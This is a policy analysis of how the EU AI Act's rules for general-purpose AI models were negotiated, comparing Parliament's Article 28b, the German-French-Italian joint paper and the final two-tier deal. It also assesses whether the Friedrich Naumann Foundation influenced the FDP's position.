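The three governments had a partial answer. Publishing suspected violations can hurt a developer whose customers have alternatives, and the prospect of sanctions may make other developers comply. Publication would work less well against a supplier that customers can hardly avoid. A better defence, which Brantner made in December, is that companies and authorities can update a code faster than lawmakers can amend a statute. That is a good reason to leave technical details to a code, but the basic duties can still be in the law.

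The critics also objected that the paper would shift burdens to the companies that use the models. The German AI Association's view (2023) is especially useful here because the association broadly sympathised with the three governments and its more than 400 members include both developers and users of models. It agreed that the Act should focus on applications, opposed a threshold based on computing power and wanted no new copyright duties. But it also asked for a clear list of minimum requirements for a defined group of model developers.

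The association argued that a small company that is responsible for a poorly documented model may give up on AI, or buy from a very large developer that can afford to cover its customers' legal risks. European model developers could therefore lose customers if the law spared model developers from obligations. The German chambers of commerce, the DIHK, took a similar middle position and said that the G7 code must not replace transparency requirements for foundation models.

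Defenders of the paper could reply that model cards would have carried much of the same information, but a customer could not have relied on a fine to back up its request. Binding disclosure might not have been expensive. Researchers at Stanford CRFM, a university centre for research on foundation models, assessed a list of disclosures item by item and judged the technical cost of most of them to be minimal, though they left out the cost of lawyers.

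Other critics wanted strict rules only for the strongest models. Daniel Privitera, head of the Berlin centre KIRA, argued for this in an interview with Visser (2023), in *AI Act*, and warned against letting US developers write their own rules. The Stanford researchers also proposed two tiers: transparency for all commercial developers, and testing, audits and risk management for models with a large impact on society.

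The governments' worry about trust is not a strong reply to this, since a small provider could still voluntarily publish a model card or have its model tested. The choice of threshold is a more serious problem. Aleph Alpha and its allies argued that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to a model's risk and that any fixed number would soon be out of date. The Stanford researchers preferred measures such as the number of users or the number of applications built on a model. These measures are more closely related to actual harm, but they are available only once a model has spread, while a developer knows the computing power before release.

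### The December deal

The final trilogue began on 6 December and produced provisional terms for general-purpose AI by early the next morning. The negotiators chose two tiers. Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets out the resulting rules. Every GPAI provider has to:

- prepare technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request;
- give companies that build on the model information about it;
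- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate other models as posing it. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk need only meet the two duties on copyright and training content.

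Brandl told the committee that, as he understood it, most of the joint paper was not in the final deal. Brantner disagreed and said the rules for ordinary models were essentially what the government had proposed. That overstated the government's success. The government had rejected two tiers and wanted no sanctions at first, but the deal contained two tiers and binding duties.

The paper's influence is easier to see in the duties dropped for ordinary models. Parliament had already given up uniform duties in October, before the paper. But under Spain's plan from that month, developers of all foundation models would have had to document internal red-teaming and evaluate their models against benchmarks. The final Act requires evaluations only for models with systemic risk. Pressure from the three governments probably contributed to this change. The codes they proposed also survived, but as a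 way to show compliance with the law instead of a substitute for it.

Corporate Europe Observatory noted that Andrulis called the outcome "fine" and that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, found it "perfectly manageable". Verfassungsblog's analysis was more critical because providers of ordinary models have no duty to reduce the risks they create.

### Germany's approval

Wissing withheld judgement in December. He told the committee that the full text was not yet available and that he wanted to examine it carefully, but that he did not want anyone to accuse him of rejecting the compromise. Meyer-Cabri said the whole government would examine the text. Reports that Wissing held out in the following weeks are consistent with these remarks, although he expressed only a reservation in them.

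Germany approved the text on 2 February 2024, when the member states' permanent representatives in Brussels backed it unanimously. Germany would probably have abstained without the FDP's agreement, so the party had evidently accepted the deal by then. It is unclear whether Wissing obtained anything in return.

### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a provider with a worldwide annual turnover of €1 billion trains a closed model with 3×10^25 operations and sells access to it in the EU. The training compute is three times the final Act's threshold.

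| | Article 28b | Joint paper | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does computing power matter? | No | No | Yes, the Act presumes systemic risk |
| Main duties | Risk reduction, data governance, testing, documentation, registration | Model card and code of conduct | The four general duties, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Role of a code | Not a substitute for the duties | Main instrument | Optional way to show compliance |
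| Highest fine | €20 million | None at first | €30 million |

Parliament's text allowed fines for such breaches of up to 2 per cent of turnover or €10 million, whichever was higher. The final Act allows up to 3 per cent or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this provider, the maximum fine is therefore higher under the compromise than under Parliament's stricter text.

The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it has to make that case itself. If it had used only 5×10^24 operations, it would normally have the four general duties under the final Act. Its duties under Article 28b and the joint paper would have been the same as for the larger model.

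A provider can show compliance by signing the code of practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all GPAI providers and one on safety and security for those with systemic-risk models. Meta attacked a draft as "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Meta refused to sign the code, but Aleph Alpha and Mistral signed. Mistral nevertheless joined other companies in July 2025 in asking for a two-year pause of the AI Act, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

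The Act lets the Commission fine GPAI providers from August 2026, a year after their duties began to apply. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but the provider in the example would have no grace period if it released its model in late 2026. The simplification package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly delay the rules for high-risk systems, and it left the core GPAI duties and the 10^25 threshold unchanged.

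## What the foundation published and whether it shaped the party's line

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation took no visible part in the dispute over foundation models. Searches found no text from 2023 in which it discusses legal duties for model developers, or any document linking it to the German, French and Italian paper. Search engines cover only a small part of its website, so a short commentary may well exist. A major study would be harder to miss, because journalists or FDP politicians would probably have cited it.

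The foundation published, commissioned and supported other work on AI, most of it about how people use the technology and which countries control it.

### Schools and chatbots

iRights.Lab's *Education & AI* (2025) is a policy paper on German schools that the foundation commissioned from this Berlin think tank. According to 4liberty.eu's *AI in Schools*, a summary on a website for liberal think tanks, the authors expect AI to help with school administration, personalised learning and the teaching of pupils with special needs. They warn against using it to replace teachers. One survey found that half of teachers already use AI, mainly to plan lessons or write exercises, while in another about 42 per cent of students reported poor internet connections.

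The recommendations are for schools and education ministries, not for the companies that train the models. Maren Jasper-Winter, one of the foundation's directors, said schools should shape their use of AI through "transparent guardrails and participatory processes". Her statement is consistent with the FDP's principle of regulating applications, but also with support for Article 28b.

The foundation runs much of its digital work from Taipei, where it reopened an office in 2021. The foundation's *Global Innovation Hub* page presents projects on quantum technology, AI in citizen participation and disinformation against women. For this office, Valentin Weber used download figures to work out which countries supply the most important AI chat apps. The foundation's *America Leads, China Is Catching Up, Europe Is Falling Behind*, an article on his study that probably dates from 2026, warns that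 whoever operates a chatbot influences what information its users see.

Wissing had expressed a similar worry about depending on California. That worry could support different policies on foundation models, such as duties for developers, since training also shapes a model's answers in other companies' products, or public funding for European competitors.

### Two books with the foundation's support

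The European Liberal Forum is the political foundation of the ALDE Party, the European party to which the FDP belongs. Together with Zavod 14, a Slovenian liberal organisation, it published one book on AI in 2023 and another in 2024, both "with the support of" the Naumann Foundation. It is unclear from the imprints whether this support was financial. Both imprints include a statement that the views are the authors' alone.

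The 2023 book *Artificial Intelligence for human-centric society* has a chapter by José-Miguel Bello y Villarino about a foundation model for education. He compares two uses for the education data that public bodies hold. They could share it with researchers and companies, or public authorities could direct the development of the model. He prefers the second option, which gives the state a larger role than the FDP usually wanted. But the chapter is about who should build a model, not what the law should require of developers such as OpenAI or Aleph Alpha.

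Other chapters have little to do with the dispute. Hodžić's *Towards emerging technologies and e-government* (2023), for example, covers digital administration in Croatia. Hin-Yan Liu doubts that conventional regulation suits a technology that changes so quickly. Gian Marco Bovenzi, however, urges the EU and its member states to write rules for the metaverse, a still unfinished network of virtual worlds. Dürr later took the opposite approach to AI, saying that business models should come before laws.

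In their introduction to *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Aristovnik, Ravšelj and Tomaževič describe the AI Act as a balance between strict rules for high-risk applications and more freedom for low-risk ones. Michele Farisco's chapter comes closest to the dispute over foundation models. It examines the Italian data protection authority's action against ChatGPT, which Wissing had criticised, and the problems of privacy, consent and inaccurate information that the case raised.

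Some contributors to the 2024 book had different priorities from the FDP. Fabio Ashtar Telarico uses Bulgaria to show how smaller and poorer member states may struggle to supervise AI. He recommends stronger authorities that large technology companies cannot capture, whereas Wissing wanted lean oversight. Dejan Ravšelj and Matej Babšek write about Slovenia's electronic welfare system and call for safeguards for vulnerable people. The FDP's parliamentary group was less concerned about such safeguards, since it wanted software eventually to approve family benefits without a caseworker.

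### The Forum's 2025 study

In November 2025 the Forum published another AI study, *Designing Europe's Future* (Cappelletti, Schulz and Borgne, 2025). Its imprint lists only the Forum as publisher and the European Parliament as co-funder, and does not mention the foundation. However, Maartje Schulz, a policy manager at the Forum, begins her introduction with a visit to the United States that she made with the foundation earlier that year. In a post about the study, Schulz (2025) calls it "a study trip on AI". She was impressed by the excitement among company founders and politicians of both parties, and wished Europe had some of their appetite for risk.

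The FDP's Svenja Hahn, by then president of the ALDE Party, wrote the foreword. She complained that fear and regulation had dominated Europe's debates on AI and asked for less red tape and easier access to capital. Schulz blamed the AI Act for unclear rules and heavy reporting burdens but still wanted guardrails. Neither repeated Dürr's demand to exempt foundation models.

In the study's opening chapter, Antonios Nestoras focuses more on building AI than on changing the Act. He estimates that Europe had less than 7 per cent of global private AI investment in 2024 and less than 5 per cent of the computing capacity for the most advanced models. He concludes that European rules will lose their force unless Europe also has computing power, data and talent. He calls for public AI infrastructure and counts the AI Act among the instruments Europe can build on.

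The Forum had previously sounded friendlier towards the Act. The day before the final trilogue began, Cappelletti and Muradyan (2023) wrote about the future of AI in *In a world where all technologies advance quickly together with AI*. In a February 2024 update, they praised the Act as a strong, flexible set of rules that supports innovation. Francesco Cappelletti then co-edited the more critical 2025 study.

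The FDP's tone changed similarly, from Stark-Watzinger's praise in January 2024 to Dürr's criticism in February 2025. Growing fear of falling behind the United States and China probably caused both changes. Schulz refers to the report on Europe's competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, while Dürr was reacting to Stargate and DeepSeek.

### Models, codes and surveillance

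None of the foundation's known texts matches the limited requirements for models that the FDP group accepted in January 2023, or Dürr's later exemption. The foundation also has no known text for or against the codes of conduct that Wissing promoted.

FDP politicians did not always agree on foundation models either. Hahn represented the liberals on the Act in Parliament's consumer protection committee. In the ALDE Party's *Svenja Hahn*, a report on the committee vote of 11 May 2023, she praised Parliament's text, which already contained Article 28b, for its "clear liberal handwriting". Her praise for the whole package does not prove that she liked this article, but it makes it harder to identify a single FDP line that the foundation could have shaped.

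People around the foundation and the party agreed most closely on state surveillance. In the same statement, Hahn welcomed the text's resistance to "conservative surveillance wishes". In January 2024 she objected to a late change that let the police use facial recognition on recorded images without a court's approval, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*. In the 2024 book, Šárka Shoup's chapter "We Do Not Want Big Brother in the EU" covers mass surveillance, biometric systems and the Act's cost to businesses.

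Humanistische Union's open letter *Menschenrechte schützen, biometrische Fernidentifizierung verbieten* makes the same connection between AI and civil rights. It calls for a ban on remote biometric identification and quotes the coalition agreement's promise of a right to anonymity. The signatories include Amnesty International, the Chaos Computer Club and LOAD, an association for liberal internet policy. The foundation is apparently not among them.

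### Shared staff and study trips

Some of the foundation's digital experts were active in LOAD. Ann Cathrin Riedel led the foundation's international digital policy and chaired LOAD from 2018 to 2024, according to Premium Speakers' *Ann Cathrin Riedel*. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Ann Cathrin Riedel* describes her as a manager at the Naumann Foundation who worked on digitalisation and innovation worldwide. Teresa Morrkopf-Widlok, who heads the Naumann Foundation's unit for global themes, also volunteers for LOAD, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Teresa Morrkopf-Widlok*.

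Other employees had relevant knowledge or contacts. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's page on *Charlotte Roderfeld*, a policy adviser who works mainly on civil rights and digital administration, lists AI among her subjects. Katharina Osthoff, who handles relations with the EU institutions, joined in September 2023, two months before the joint paper. She had worked in the European Parliament and the Bundestag, but on foreign affairs with a focus on Asia, according to the foundation's page on *Katharina Osthoff*.

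These connections, like the presence of FDP politicians among the trustees, do not show whether ideas passed from the foundation to the party or the other way. A civil rights lawyer at the foundation may influence an FDP politician, but the two may also have joined the same associations because they already agreed.

Schulz's introduction is good evidence that study trips can be persuasive. But her trip took place in 2025, too late to affect the joint paper and probably too late to affect Dürr's demand in February of that year. The Taipei office also promotes a study programme in Washington and Austin, on which a Taiwanese investor and former legislator wrote about technology cooperation between democracies. No foundation event on the AI Act from before the joint paper has been found.

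### Who came first

Where the foundation's projects and the FDP's papers share a subject, the party usually wrote about it first.

| Subject | FDP | Foundation or Forum |
|---|---|---|
| The OECD's definition of AI | January 2023 | 2024 book |
| Biometric surveillance | January 2023 | 2024 book |
| AI and equal opportunity in education | November 2023 | School paper, May 2025 |
| The finished AI Act as a burden on innovation | August 2024 | Forum study, November 2025 |

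Even a close match between the party's position and the foundation's publications may not be evidence of influence, because both could draw independently on another source, such as the OECD's definition of AI. In January 2023, the FDP group wanted the Act's definition to move closer to the OECD's. In the 2024 book, Đorđe Krivokapić, Andrea Nikolić and Ivona Živković trace how the OECD's definition guided the negotiators. The OECD revised it in November 2023, dropping the condition that humans set a system's objectives and adding content such as text and images to the possible outputs.

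Education is similar. In *Chancen Künstlicher Intelligenz umfassend nutzen* (2023), the FDP's parliamentary group said that AI could bring equal opportunity in education much closer. The school paper that the foundation commissioned was more cautious. It came out a year and a half later, after the FDP had lost its seats in the Bundestag.

The order is less clear for general criticism of the EU's approach. *A Creative European Approach to Digital Intelligence* (2022), a joint project of the European Liberal Forum and the Austrian liberal think tank NEOS Lab, objected to the EU's focus on risks and deficits a year before the FDP group's first paper. It argued that Europe should build on its strengths in areas such as health care and embedded systems. FDP politicians may have read it, but the Naumann Foundation was not the Forum's partner on the paper.

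FDP ministers are also not known to have credited the foundation with any idea for the AI Act. In the Bundestag's digital committee, Brantner traced the joint paper to the Rome meeting, and Wissing presented the G7 code as his own proposal. Politicians do not always name their advisers, so the foundation may still have advised them informally. But the evidence for Aleph Alpha's influence is far stronger, because its meetings and lobby papers are on record.

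Shared convictions explain the overlap on surveillance and innovation well enough, but they explain less about foundation models, because liberals disagreed about how to regulate them. In *EU AI Act*, the German think tank cep argued from ordoliberalism, the view that the state should set firm rules to keep markets competitive. It welcomed the Act's stricter regime for foundation models because this placed liability where it was effective. It also said that the codes of conduct in the joint paper "would not have been enough" to make models safe, given the commercial pressure on the few dominant companies. The Naumann Foundation could have defended either position as liberal, so its closeness to the FDP does not show what advice, if any, it gave the party in 2023.
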